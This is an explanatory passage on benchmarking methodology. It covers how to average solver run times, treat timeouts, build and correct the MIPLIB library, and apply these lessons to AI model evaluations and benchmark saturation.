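|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Instance 2 | 20 | 18 |
| Instance 3 | 400 | 380 |
| Arithmetic mean | 140 | 133 |
| Geometric mean | 9.3 | 19.0 |
| Shifted geometric mean, shift of 1 second | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| Shifted geometric mean, shift of 10 seconds | 39.9 | 39.3 |

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the times divided by their number. B is faster by this measure, mostly because it saves 20 seconds on the longest instance. A's lead of 0.9 seconds on the shortest instance hardly affects the sum.

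The geometric mean of N times is the Nth root of their product. Halving a run time has the same effect on it whether the run took two seconds or two hours. A is ten times as fast on the first instance, while B is 11% faster on the second and 5% faster on the third, so A's geometric mean is about half of B's. Few users would agree that A is twice as fast, since it saves less than a second on the first instance and is slower on the other two. *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (Maher, Ralphs and Shinano, 2021) points out that a few long runs can dominate an arithmetic mean and a few very short ones can dominate a geometric mean. Both are likely on a varied test set. In the paper's experiments, SCIP's times on the MIPLIB 2010 instances that it solved ranged from 0.02 to 4,414 seconds.

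Solver developers therefore mostly use the shifted geometric mean, which Maher and colleagues trace to Tobias Achterberg's 2007 thesis. The tester adds a constant s to every time, takes the geometric mean, and subtracts s again:

[(t₁ + s) · (t₂ + s) · … · (t_N + s)]^(1/N) − s

With s = 10 seconds, the times on the first instance become 10.1 and 11 in the formula, so they differ by 9% instead of a factor of ten. B's small leads on the other two instances outweigh that difference, and B finishes just ahead. Differences between times far below s barely affect the mean, while for times far above s the mean depends almost entirely on ratios. Raising the shift from zero moves the result from the ordinary geometric mean towards the arithmetic mean.

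The choice of shift can decide the ranking. A is ahead with a shift of 1 second but falls behind once the shift exceeds about 6.4 seconds, and Mittelmann gives 10 seconds as typical. Achterberg's *Constraint Integer Programming* reports a similar effect in real tests. On seven related instances, one rule for choosing where to split was 18% slower than the default by geometric mean, 1% faster by shifted geometric mean and 30% faster by total time.

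Using a different shift often doesn't change the conclusions. *Lookback for Learning to Branch*, a 2022 paper on choosing splits with machine learning, originally used a shift of 1 for both run times and node counts. It then repeated the calculation with shifts of 10 seconds and 100 nodes and reached the same conclusions. Such a check takes minutes, and *Presolving for GPU-Accelerated First-Order LP Solvers* (2026) reports the mean with both shifts.

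The shift also allows run times of zero, which would make an ordinary geometric mean zero. For example, *H-PDLP* (2026), a paper on a linear programming solver, excludes preprocessing from its run times and records zero seconds for instances that preprocessing solves by itself.

### What to do with timeouts

When a solver reaches the time limit, the tester knows only that it would have needed longer. *H-PDLP* and *Presolving for GPU-Accelerated First-Order LP Solvers* both count such a run as if it had finished at the limit. This is simple, but it favors solvers that time out more often. Suppose one solver needs 3,000 seconds for an instance and another needs 30,000. With a one-hour limit, the recorded times are 3,000 and 3,600 seconds, so the second solver looks 20% slower. With a ten-hour limit, both solvers finish and the second looks ten times slower.

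The same effect can hide progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a comparison of CPLEX and Gurobi versions spanning 21 years on 1,892 mixed-integer programs, in which speed doubled every 13 months. The older versions probably reached the time limit more often, which made them look faster than they were, so the true doubling time was probably shorter.

Leaving out the timeouts causes other problems. To compare solvers on the same instances, a tester would have to drop every instance that any solver failed to solve. Dolan and Moré (2001), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, object that this biases the results against the most robust solvers, which get no credit for the hard instances that only they can solve. Averaging each solver's times over only the instances it solved is no better, because failing on the instances that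 would take it longest can then improve its average.

A tester can also count each timeout as a multiple of the time limit. The SAT competitions, which are contests for programs that solve logic problems, use PAR2, an average that counts a timeout as twice the limit. PAR10 counts it as ten times the limit. Krupke (2025), in *Benchmarking your Model*, notes that ten is conventional but arbitrary. The choice of multiple can greatly change how solvers compare. In Mittelmann's run on 240 MIPLIB instances, COPT left 21 unsolved and HiGHS left 78, and COPT was 7.4 times as fast by shifted geometric mean. If that mean counts unsolved instances at the limit of 7,200 seconds, counting them at ten times the limit would raise the factor to about 12.6.

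In *On the evaluation of (meta-)solver approaches*, Amadini, Gabbrielli and colleagues (2022) describe a case in which the treatment of timeouts helped to swap the first and last places in a ranking. They compared results for six programs that pick a suitable solver for each problem, on 15 collections of problems. A score based on PAR10 ranked a program called ASAP first and one based on random forests, a machine learning method, last. The scoring rule of the MiniZinc Challenge, which awards points on each problem for beating other programs, reversed those two places. The random-forest program was faster than ASAP on 11,983 problems and slower on 3,618, but many of its wins were on easy problems, where it saved little time, and ASAP solved more problems within the limit. Amadini and colleagues think it fair to call ASAP the better program, which seems right if a user mainly needs the problem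 solved.

The PAR10-based score has a defect of its own. It measures how much of the gap between the best single solver and the virtual best solver a program closes. (The virtual best solver is imaginary and matches the fastest real solver on every instance.) With m for the total PAR10 of each, the score is

(m_single − m_program) / (m_single − m_virtual)

On a collection of travelling-salesman problems, the best single solver was almost as good as the virtual best, so the denominator was tiny. The random-forest program scored −19.2, although it solved more than 90% of the problems. It would have needed perfect scores on about 20 other collections to make up for that one.

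No treatment of timeouts suits every purpose, so testers report the number of instances solved beside the mean. *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks*, a website with interactive charts, shows why readers need both. In a January 2026 test on large linear programs, NVIDIA's cuOpt had the best mean time but solved 97% of the 65 instances, while COPT solved all of them. In a test on 31 quadratic problems, COPT beat SHOT by 2% on mean time, but SHOT solved 81% and COPT 77%, a difference of one instance. Someone who cares most about getting an answer might reasonably choose COPT for the linear programs and SHOT for the quadratic problems, although neither had the best mean time in the test for which it would be chosen.

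### Performance profiles

Dolan and Moré wanted a method that needed no penalty and discarded no instances. For each instance, they divide every solver's time by the fastest solver's time. A solver's performance profile is a curve showing the share of instances on which this ratio was at most τ, for every τ from 1 upwards:

p(τ) = (number of instances with ratio ≤ τ) / (number of all instances)

At τ = 1, the curve gives the share of instances on which the solver was fastest, and at the far right, the share it solved at all. This shows a trade-off that a single average would hide. In one of Dolan and Moré's tests, the solver LOQO was fastest on about 61% of the problems, but SNOPT eventually solved the most, more than 90%.

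The curves can mislead readers who use them to rank more than two solvers. *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software* (Gould and Scott, 2016) gives an example with five problems. The last two rows of the table show how many problems each solver finished within twice the best time.

| | Solver A | Solver B | Solver C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Problem 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
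| Problem 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Problem 4 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Problem 5 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Within twice the best, all three compared | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Within twice the best, without A | | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

With all three solvers in the graph, C looks better than B. If the tester removes A, B looks better than C, although neither solver's times have changed. B and C were both far behind A on problems 4 and 5, so the profile at this factor doesn't show that B was four times as fast as C on each.

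Gould and Scott first noticed the effect in real data. On 207 least-squares problems, the solver mi35 had the lowest of three curves for factors up to 5. When they removed the leading solver, mi35 beat the other remaining solver for every factor up to 10. They suggest drawing a series of graphs, removing the best solver each time. The second-best solver can matter a great deal in practice because a user may not have access to the best one, as *Nested Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software* (2018) also notes.

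Mittelmann objects that N solvers would need N − 1 graphs, and according to his benchmark page, he uses the shifted geometric mean instead. Each solver's mean depends only on its own times, so removing a third solver can't reverse the order of the other two. But the mean doesn't show how often a solver was fast or how often it failed. A cactus plot, which shows how many instances each solver finished within a given number of seconds, keeps much of that information, and each solver's curve is still independent of the other solvers.

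### Scoring the whole run

All of these methods reduce each run to the time it took to finish. But a delivery company with ten minutes to plan tomorrow's routes wants the best plan it can get in that time, and may prefer a good plan after one minute to a proof that a plan is optimal. The primal integral, which Timo Berthold introduced in 2013, measures how good a solver's best plan so far was throughout the run.

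GAMS uses it in MIPfeas, the benchmark it launched in March 2026 with 233 MIPLIB instances and a limit of 600 seconds. At every moment t, the solver has a penalty p(t). The penalty is 2 if the solver has not found any permitted plan. Otherwise it is usually the relative distance between the cost of its best plan so far, x(t), and the lowest possible cost, x*:

p(t) = (x(t) − x*) / max(|x(t)|, |x*|)

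The primal integral is the average penalty over the run, (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ p(t) dt, so it lies between 0 and 2, and lower is better.

In the warehouse problem, the best plan costs €2,200. Renting warehouses 1 and 3 instead costs €3,200, which gives a penalty of 0.3125. Suppose a solver finds the €3,200 plan after 60 seconds and the best plan after 300. Its primal integral is (60 × 2 + 240 × 0.3125) / 600 = 0.325. A second solver finds the €3,200 plan after 6 seconds and the best plan only after 500, and gets 0.277. The second solver wins because the measure penalises having no plan so heavily. GAMS defends this by arguing that businesses would find having no plan a much greater obstacle than having a poor one. The penalty of 2 is probably too high for a company that can fall back on last week's plan.

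Averaging over the instances is still necessary here, and the choice of average reversed a ranking in the first MIPfeas results. Lower numbers are better in the first three rows.

| March 2026 | cuOpt (H100 graphics processor) | HiGHS |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the primal integral | 0.259 | 0.359 |
| Shifted geometric mean (shift of 0.001) | 0.065 | 0.057 |
| Median | 0.065 | 0.048 |
| Instances with any permitted plan | 225 | 212 |
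| Instances with proven optimum | 57 | 97 |

HiGHS found no plan on 21 instances, and cuOpt found none on 8. Each failure adds 2 to a solver's sum, and the 13 extra failures account for more than the difference between the arithmetic means. HiGHS did better on a typical instance, and the shifted geometric mean gives more weight to typical instances. GAMS reports that Berthold's original paper used the arithmetic mean because the gap is already scaled. GAMS says it added the shifted geometric mean after a discussion with Berthold, because the values span several orders of magnitude. The shift has to be tiny because the scale ends at 2. A shift of 10 would make the result almost identical to the arithmetic mean.

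By October, with new versions of both solvers running on the same type of machine, cuOpt led on both means (0.067 to 0.305 and 0.009 to 0.045). HiGHS still proved optimality on more problems, 128 to 86. The primal integral doesn't measure whether a solver proves optimality, so GAMS also reports that count.

A solver that finds good plans sooner can also end with a worse one. *Presolve heuristics in HiGHS* (2026) uses the MIPfeas instances and time limit but also reports the gap at the end of the run, on the reasoning that finding a good plan sooner is an improvement only if the final plan is no worse. Maher and colleagues discuss a related measure, the primal-dual integral, which uses the gap between the best plan and the proven bound. It rewards progress towards a proof, and the tester doesn't need to know the optimum in advance.

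### Which mean suits which AI result

For pass-or-fail results, the arithmetic mean is the right choice. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the mean is the share of tasks passed, which is also the chance of success on a task picked at random from the test. A single failure would make the geometric mean zero, regardless of the other results.

The geometric mean also works badly for combining percentages from several benchmarks. Suppose one model scores 90%, 80% and 1% on three tests, and another scores 70%, 60% and 3%. The arithmetic means are 57% and 44%, but the geometric means are 19% and 23%. Two points on the hardest test outweigh 20 points on each of the others because the geometric mean depends on ratios, and 3 is three times 1. Scores that low are often mostly noise, especially on tests whose makers selected questions that models had failed.

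The geometric mean is more useful for speedup factors, which come up when an evaluation measures how much a model can speed up a program or a training run. Suppose a model makes one program twice as fast and another half as fast. The arithmetic mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, so the new programs appear 25% faster. If the tester instead measures how much faster the old programs are than the new ones, the factors are 0.5 and 2, and the old programs also appear 25% faster. The geometric mean is 1 both ways. Iqbal and John, in *Confusion by All Means*, call this the fundamental reason to average such ratios on a logarithmic scale, which is what a geometric mean does.

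Iqbal and John show how a single extreme ratio can distort the geometric mean. They studied results for more than 2,000 computers on a suite of 12 programs from SPEC, an organisation that publishes computer benchmarks. Manufacturers had found compiler settings that made one of the programs, a quantum physics library, run extremely fast on machines with several processors. All ten top-ranked machines had a speedup above 600 on that program. If the other eleven programs had speedups of 30, a speedup of 600 on the twelfth would raise the geometric mean from 30 to 38.5. Iqbal and John recommend treating outliers separately and reporting a measure of spread, so that readers would notice something odd had happened.

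AI evaluations are vulnerable to the same problem. If a model speeds up one program of 20 by a factor of 1,000, perhaps because of a timing error, and leaves the other 19 unchanged, the geometric mean is 1.41, which looks like a respectable speedup. The geometric mean is much safer than the arithmetic mean, which would be 51, but readers should also see the individual factors. The tester must also decide what to record when the model's program doesn't work. Recording a speedup of zero would make the geometric mean zero, while recording a factor of 1 is defensible if the user can keep the old program.

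Time, token counts and costs per task also vary widely, so a shifted geometric mean suits a general comparison of efficiency, but a budget requires an arithmetic mean. If the run times in the first table were dollars, the three jobs would cost $420 with solver A and $399 with solver B, so a customer with those jobs would save money with B whatever the geometric means were. Iqbal and John likewise distinguish a known workload, for which a weighted arithmetic mean is correct, from a sample that represents a wider population of programs. The $26.54 per task that Artificial Analysis reports for Fable 5.2 is useful to a buyer only if it is an arithmetic mean, which can be multiplied by the number of tasks to give the total cost.

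Low cost can also reflect failure, since a model that gives up early uses few tokens. Dividing the average cost by the share of tasks solved gives the cost per solved task, which plays a similar role to the number solved in a solver table. Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same score on CursorBench. If those scores are shares of tasks solved, each solved task cost $5.19 with Fable 5.1 and $8.47 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

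### Composite scores for AI models

Several organisations combine many benchmarks into one figure for each model. The intelligence index from Artificial Analysis, for example, is a weighted average of benchmark scores. As with the shifted geometric mean, adding a third model can't change the order of two others, unless the index includes scores that depend on other models, such as Elo ratings.

The ranking of models can easily change with the choice of tests. Suppose one model scores 98%, 60% and 30% on three benchmarks and another scores 97%, 55% and 37%. With equal weights, the second leads by 63.0 to 62.7. Without the third benchmark, the first leads by 79 to 76. Even with equal weights, a benchmark on which models differ by 20 points affects the average far more than one on which they all score between 95% and 98%. Readers who disagree with the weights can calculate their own average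 if they have the separate scores.

A weighted average also requires every model to have taken every test. The capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group, gets around this with a statistical model. Each AI model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch AI estimates all of these numbers together from whatever scores are available. Old and new models can therefore appear on one scale, even if the old ones were evaluated on tests that are now too easy and the new ones on more recent tests.

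A drawback is that a model's position can depend on the other models in the data. Suppose model P has taken only test 1 and scored 70%, while model Q has taken only test 2 and scored 60%. Their only link is a third model that has taken both. If the third model scored 50% on test 1 and 30% on test 2, test 2 must be much harder, and Q ranks higher (assuming equal slopes). If it scored 45% on test 2, P ranks higher. This resembles the flaw that Gould and Scott found in performance profiles. With dozens of models and many shared tests, one model has much less influence, but two closely ranked models with few tests in common could still swap places. Publishing the ranking again with some models and benchmarks left out would show how stable it is.

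METR's time horizon measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which we can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of four hours is easier to interpret than an index value of 150, and it doesn't depend on which other AI models METR has tested.

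A model's time horizon depends on the tasks, how long humans take on them and the chosen success rate. Suppose one model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and β = 0.6, and another has 8 hours and β = 1. The first model's 80% horizon is only one hour, while the second's is two, so a company that can't check the work would be better off with the second.

In the method it published in 2025, METR estimates the human time for a task as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. A geometric mean is sensible for times that vary so much, but leaving out the people who failed creates the same bias as averaging a solver's times over only the instances it solved. This bias probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are.

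The horizon also has a version of the timeout problem. If a model passes nearly all of the longest tasks, the data don't show the task length at which its success rate would fall to half, just as a timeout doesn't show when the solver would have finished. METR could not establish an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5 for this reason. An estimate in this range depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, so a lower bound in hours is more informative than a precise figure.

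### Scores at different budgets

The best system can depend on how long the user is willing to wait. On one nurse-rostering problem that Krupke describes, Hexaly had the best roster early in the run, and CP-SAT later overtook it. Gurobi had a poor roster for most of the run but eventually found the best one and proved it optimal. Curves of score against cost or time, like those in Anthropic's system card, give the same kind of information about AI models.

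A single number can summarize such a curve, as the primal integral does for a solver. For example, two models might have these scores.

| Budget per task | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | 30% |
| $10 | 60% | 60% |
| $100 | 65% | 80% |
| Average height of the curve, ordinary dollar scale | 61.8% | 67.7% |
| Average height of the curve, logarithmic dollar scale | 58.8% | 57.5% |

The averages come from joining the points with straight lines. On an ordinary scale, the stretch from $10 to $100 makes up 91% of the width, so Y wins. On a logarithmic scale, which AI developers often use for such charts, that stretch makes up half the width, and X wins. MIPfeas has less of this difficulty because seconds are an agreed unit and GAMS fixes the limit at 600 of them. AI evaluations have no standard range of budgets, so a developer could choose one that favours its own model.

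The curves also differ in how testers obtain them. A solver keeps the best plan it has found, so its result never gets worse during a run, and one run provides the whole curve. An AI agent may break a program that worked ten minutes earlier. A grader could score the agent's files at intervals, but an agent given an hour may have nothing usable after ten minutes, even if it could have finished a simpler version in that time. To measure what it can do in ten minutes, a tester has to run it again and tell it about the limit. A curve with five budgets therefore takes up to five sets of runs, although the low-budget runs are short.

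For most readers, the separate points are more useful than their average. A customer who will spend $1 per task should choose X and one who will spend $100 should choose Y, whichever has the larger area under its curve.

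## How is a benchmark library chosen, checked and replaced?

A solver's average score depends on the test problems. If a library contained mostly rostering problems, the solver with the best rostering techniques would rank first whichever mean was used. A tester who chooses instances alone can unintentionally bias the result, so most comparisons of MIP solvers use the same library, MIPLIB. Its organisers have had to choose the instances, check the answers, and replace the set whenever solvers became too good for it.

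### Editions of MIPLIB

The first two versions of MIPLIB date from 1992, and new editions followed in 1996, 2003, 2010 and 2017. The 2003 edition had 60 instances, of which 35 were unsolved when it appeared and only four remained unsolved by the end of 2010. Koch and colleagues report in their article on MIPLIB 2010 that researchers often used only the part of the 2003 set that suited their topic, which left them with very few instances. The 2010 edition therefore had 361 instances in several overlapping sets. One was a benchmark set of 87 instances, each solvable within two hours by at least one solver. Another contained 164 instances that no solver had finished in that time.

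The 87 instances soon became too easy for solvers. Gleixner and colleagues show this with Mittelmann's results for CPLEX, Gurobi and Xpress. The virtual best solver, which matches the fastest of the three on each instance, had a shifted geometric mean time of 36.3 seconds when the set came out in 2011 and 13.5 seconds in December 2018, on the same hardware. The virtual worst solver, which matches the slowest, improved from 113.0 to 31.3 seconds. That is a gain of roughly 16% a year from better algorithms alone.

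New editions of MIPLIB follow an "unofficial seven year schedule", according to *MIPLIB 2024 Submission Now Open*, a notice on GAMS's user forum. MIPLIB accepted submissions for the next edition, MIPLIB 2024, until 30 November 2024. In March 2026, Mittelmann still expected it to appear soon and wondered whether it would be "AI-proof". It had probably not appeared by November 2026, when *Log-Driven Semantic Tuning for Mixed Integer Programming Solvers* (2026) still used the 2017 benchmark set as the official one. That set came out in November 2018, so it has been in use for about eight years.

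### From 5,721 submissions to 240 instances

For the 2010 edition, eight teams examined 659 candidates independently and then agreed on a selection by hand. For the 2017 edition, the organisers wrote most of their requirements as mathematical constraints and used a solver to find a selection that met them. The number of instances fell in these steps.

| Stage | Instances |
|---|---|
| Submissions | 5,721 |
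| After removing trivial instances | 5,666 |
| After thinning out large families | 2,182 |
| Collection | 1,065 |
| Part of the collection suitable for benchmarking | 499 |
| Benchmark set | 240 |

Between November 2016 and August 2017, 66 people sent in 3,670 instances, and the organisers added 2,051 from the previous call. Many came from NEOS, a free online service where users had solved more than a million MIPs in three years. The organisers first dropped 55 instances that simple clean-up either solved or reduced to ordinary linear programs.

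The number of submissions varied widely between families. One family, about planning production in batches, had 360 instances that used the same model with different data. Gleixner and colleagues described every instance by 105 features, including its size, the share of yes-or-no variables and the range of its coefficients, and used these to calculate how different any two instances were. From each family with more than ten instances, they chose ten so that the two most similar were as different as possible. They reduced families of six to ten instances to five. Each selection required solving a MIP, which took Gurobi about 800 seconds for the largest family.

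The next step was to balance the whole collection. The features fall into 11 groups, for example size, types of variable and types of constraint. For each group, an algorithm sorted the instances into clusters of similar ones. The number chosen from a cluster then had to satisfy

(1 − ε) · δ · y ≤ number chosen ≤ (1 + ε) · δ · y

Here δ measures how varied the cluster is, y is a scale that the solver sets once for each feature group, and ε is the tolerance, which the organisers set at 0.5. Suppose y = 1 and two clusters have δ = 10 and δ = 14. The selection must include between 5 and 15 instances from the first and between 7 and 21 from the second, even if one contains ten times as many candidates as the other. The lower limit does not apply to unusually small clusters, and the upper limit does not apply to unusually large ones. The organisers needed an optimization solver because every instance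 belongs to one cluster in each of the 11 feature groups, so a choice that improves the balance in size may upset the balance in constraint types.

The organisers also required at least one instance from every submitter and allowed no more than five from any family. At most a third of the instances could come from NEOS, because its users are anonymous and the organisers knew little about the applications. At most a fifth could have only yes-or-no decisions, since such problems are often puzzles and less often come from industry. Within these limits, the solver maximised the size of the collection, counting an instance twice if it was suitable for benchmarking.

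These rules make the selection more transparent, but they still require a lot of judgement. The collection would have had 740 instances with a tolerance of 0.3 and 1,140 with 0.9. With 0.1, no selection could satisfy all the constraints. Gleixner and colleagues acknowledge that their result is one of many defensible ones.

### Making the benchmark set fair to eight solvers

The organisers ran eight solvers on all 5,721 submitted instances, for up to four hours each, to find out which were suitable for benchmarking. This took almost 40 processor-years. An instance was suitable if at least one solver finished it within four hours, at least half of the solvers needed ten seconds or more, and the solvers' answers were consistent. Other rules excluded instances with awkward numbers or features that not every solver supports.

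| Reason | Instances excluded |
|---|---|
| No solver finished within four hours | 1,958 |
| Too easy for the median solver | 741 |
| Numbers of very different sizes in one constraint or in the objective | 552 |
| Very large coefficients | 525 |
| Conditional constraints | 437 |
| Conflicting answers | 334 |

Some instances broke several rules, and 3,407 of the 5,666 broke at least one.

Judging difficulty by eight solvers avoids the worst effects of filtering by one solver's failures, but the final choice of 240 instances could still have favoured some solvers by accident, for example by including most of the instances on which SCIP is unusually slow. The organisers therefore grouped the 499 suitable instances in three ways for each solver: by the rank order of its run times, by its time relative to the fastest of the other solvers, and by fixed ranges of run time. The benchmark set had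 to draw on all of these groups roughly in proportion to their size, as well as on the clusters of features. With a tolerance of 0.5, one group could still be represented at three times the rate of another.

A set that mirrors what solvers can do today may soon be too easy. To counteract this, the organisers gave each instance a selection weight of 1 + √t/20, where t is the fastest solver's time in seconds. An instance that took the fastest solver 100 seconds had a weight of 1.5, and one that took 10,000 seconds had a weight of 6. The full set also had to run in a reasonable time. A hypothetical solver that took the median time on each instance, with a two-hour limit per instance, would need about 14 days for all 240, well below the organisers' ceiling of 32 days.

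The median solver needed more than four hours on almost half of the instances in the resulting benchmark set. For four of the eight solvers, the set was significantly harder than the 499 instances it came from, and for the other four the difference was not significant. Gleixner and colleagues take this as evidence that the set is hard and representative. Knowing whether the extra difficulty changed the solvers' ranking would be more reassuring, but they don't report it.

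The committee included developers of rival solvers, and employees of Gurobi, FICO, SAS, MOSEK and MathWorks co-wrote the article. This mix gave some further protection, because each company had a reason to object to rules that helped a competitor. The committee couldn't control how companies used the set afterwards, and a dispute over a subset of it broke out at the conference where it was released.

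Gleixner and colleagues advise anyone choosing a solver for one application to look at results on the relevant kinds of instance and at criteria other than speed, rather than at the average. This advice is especially important because the organisers deliberately kept common types of problem from dominating the benchmark set, so its mix isn't meant to match what users solve in practice. An airline that solves the same kind of crew-planning problem every night would learn more from testing solvers on a dozen of its own instances than from the benchmark.

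Researchers with little computing time often run only part of the set. *Log-Driven Semantic Tuning*, for example, draws 60 of the 240 instances at random and then drops one that SCIP can't finish simplifying within ten minutes. A random draw favours no solver on average, but it loses the balance the organisers built into the full set. Mittelmann insists that only the full set of 240 is a benchmark set.

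### How the organisers check the answers

A solver that reports a wrong answer quickly would look good in a table of run times. Since 2010, MIPLIB has come with a solution checker, a program that uses exact arithmetic to test the plan a solver returns against the original instance. It checks that the plan satisfies every constraint, that the integer variables have whole-number values, and that the objective value matches the one the solver reported. It can't check in general that no better plan exists.

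The checker has to allow for rounding errors. The 2010 version let a plan exceed the limit in a constraint aᵀx ≤ u by 0.0001. That was too strict for constraints with very large numbers, where rounding errors are larger. The 2017 version accepts the plan if

aᵀx − u ≤ 10⁻⁵ · max(P, N, |u|, 1)

where P is the sum of the positive terms in aᵀx and N is the sum of the negative ones without their minus signs. If the numbers in a constraint are around one million, the plan may exceed the limit by about 10. Whole-number variables may be off by 0.0001.

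Even tiny tolerances can change the answer to a badly written problem. Suppose someone doesn't know the capacity of warehouse 1 in the earlier example and, to be safe, writes x₁ ≤ 10,000,000y₁. A solver can then set y₁ to 0.00001, which counts as zero within the tolerance, and still assign all 100 truckloads to that warehouse. The rent comes to less than one cent instead of €800. A solver with a stricter tolerance would count the full rent and report a different optimum, although neither solver has a bug. The benchmark set excludes such instances by requiring the largest coefficient in a constraint to be at most a million times the smallest.

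The second check compares the solvers with each other. On the instance bc1, seven of the eight solvers found an optimal value of 3.338. The eighth reported 3.418 as the optimum because it had wrongly discarded the part of the search that contained the better plan. Results also conflict if one solver reports a proof that no plan has a value below a certain number and another finds a valid plan that does. The organisers excluded about 330 instances with conflicting answers (the article gives both 328 and 334), but kept those where the cause was clearly a bug in one solver. This check works well because two contradictory proofs can't both be right, but it misses errors that all the solvers share.

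### Corrections after release

Two faulty instances got through the selection. One has no valid plan in exact arithmetic, but two solvers had returned matching optimal values for it. For the other, the only solver that gave an answer during the selection reported that no plan existed, but half a year after the release someone submitted a plan that was valid within the tolerances.

Deleting the two instances would have disturbed the balance, so the organisers solved a variant of the original selection problem to find the smallest change that would keep the set balanced. According to MIPLIB's news page, they exchanged five instances. The new list came out in June 2019 as version 2 of the benchmark set, and MIPLIB's download page still offers version 1, labelled as deprecated. Researchers who name the version therefore tell readers exactly which 240 instances they used.

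The news page records other mistakes. In January 2019, the organisers corrected 29 files that differed from instances of the same name in older editions, in a few cases because their rows or columns were in a different order. Since reordering can greatly change a solver's run time, results on the two versions weren't comparable. For almost a year after version 2 came out, the ready-made download of the benchmark set still contained version 1. In July 2023, an instance listed as having no valid plan turned out to have one.

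MIPLIB also keeps numbered lists of which instances are easy, hard or open. "Easy" originally meant that a good solver needed at most an hour on an ordinary computer, and "open" means that nobody has proved an optimum. The list of best known answers had reached version 36 by January 2026. According to MIPLIB's changelog, one update in 2024 moved 30 instances to "easy" and improved the best known answers for 44 others. Anyone can submit a better answer, and the solution checker makes it easy to verify.

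### Measuring progress when the old solvers fail

New editions make long-term progress hard to measure, because old solvers can't finish many of the new instances and new solvers finish many old ones too quickly to time. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) ran solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same modern computer and compared the fastest solver from each period on each instance. On 105 MIPs that both generations solved within 24 hours, the new solvers were about 50 times as fast on average.

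That figure leaves out the biggest improvement. The MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set has 240 instances, including 149 that none of the old solvers could finish within 24 hours. The new solvers solved all 149, in 104 seconds on average. Testers could include these instances by counting each timeout as the time limit or some multiple of it, but the result would then depend almost entirely on the limit and multiple they chose.

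| Time limit | Timeouts counted at the limit | At 10 times the limit | At 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 times as fast | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 times as fast | 1,647 | 8,125 |

All six numbers come from comparing the same two generations of solvers on the same benchmark set. Koch and colleagues report a 50-fold speed-up on the instances that both generations solved and, as a separate result, that 62% of instances could be solved only by the new generation.

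Even the factor of 50 is approximate. Instances usually enter a library because somebody found them difficult, which makes later progress look larger. Developers have also tuned their newer solvers on MIPLIB instances, which probably inflates the figure further. On the other hand, people avoid writing models that the solvers of their time can't handle, so the library contains too few of the problems that have only recently become practical.

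Koch and colleagues estimate that hardware also became about 20 times faster over the same period, for a combined speed-up of around 1,000. The split between hardware and software gains seems different for SAT solvers, which solve logic problems. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes an experiment by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, who ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999 and early-2000s solvers on modern machines. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so software and hardware had contributed about equally.

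Such comparisons need copies of the old systems. Koch and colleagues struggled to find solver programs from 2001 that still ran, and considered twenty years about the limit for such comparisons. AI testers may run into this problem much sooner. They can keep the weights of an open model, but once a developer withdraws a closed one, nobody outside the company can run it on a new test.

The same two-part report would work for AI when both generations of a model are available. A tester could report how many tasks only the newer model solves, and compare cost or time on the tasks that both solve. If an older model passes 40 of 100 tasks and a newer one passes 80, the scores don't show whether the newer model is cheaper on the 40 tasks that the older one passed. For a company that already uses the older model for those tasks, a lower cost may matter more than the number of new tasks solved.

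### Errors and saturation in AI benchmarks

Known error rates in AI benchmarks are often far higher than two instances in 240. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) re-checked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand and estimated that about 6.5% of all its questions contain an error. The rates are even higher on some harder tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt.

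An error rate of 6.5% does little harm when models score 50%, but it can decide the ranking when they score above 90%. If all the errors were wrong official answers, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 93.5%, and another model could score higher only by matching some of the wrong answers.

In February 2026, OpenAI said it no longer used SWE-bench Verified because models had seen some of the tasks and their solutions in training, and because the grading was faulty. It had audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. It found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions, even though software developers had screened all 500 tasks for OpenAI in 2024.

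Faulty tasks are more common among those that good models fail, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. A model that always wrote correct code could lose up to 16 points on these tasks alone. Once leading models scored around 80%, faulty tests could have caused much of the remaining gap.

AI benchmarks also become too easy much faster than solver benchmarks. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) reviews a forecast that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of the year. Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters, but models had reached 94% by September. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Anthropic's score rose by 22 points between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which came out two months apart.

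Part of the difference is in how the two fields score results. A pass rate can't go above 100%, but run time can keep falling for years after a solver can finish every instance. Gleixner and colleagues found that the virtual best solver could finish all 87 instances of the 2010 benchmark set within an hour. The set still distinguished between solvers, because the median solver timed out after four hours on five instances. An AI benchmark on which several models score 98% could likewise still be useful for comparing cost and speed.

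### What works for a benchmark that lasts months

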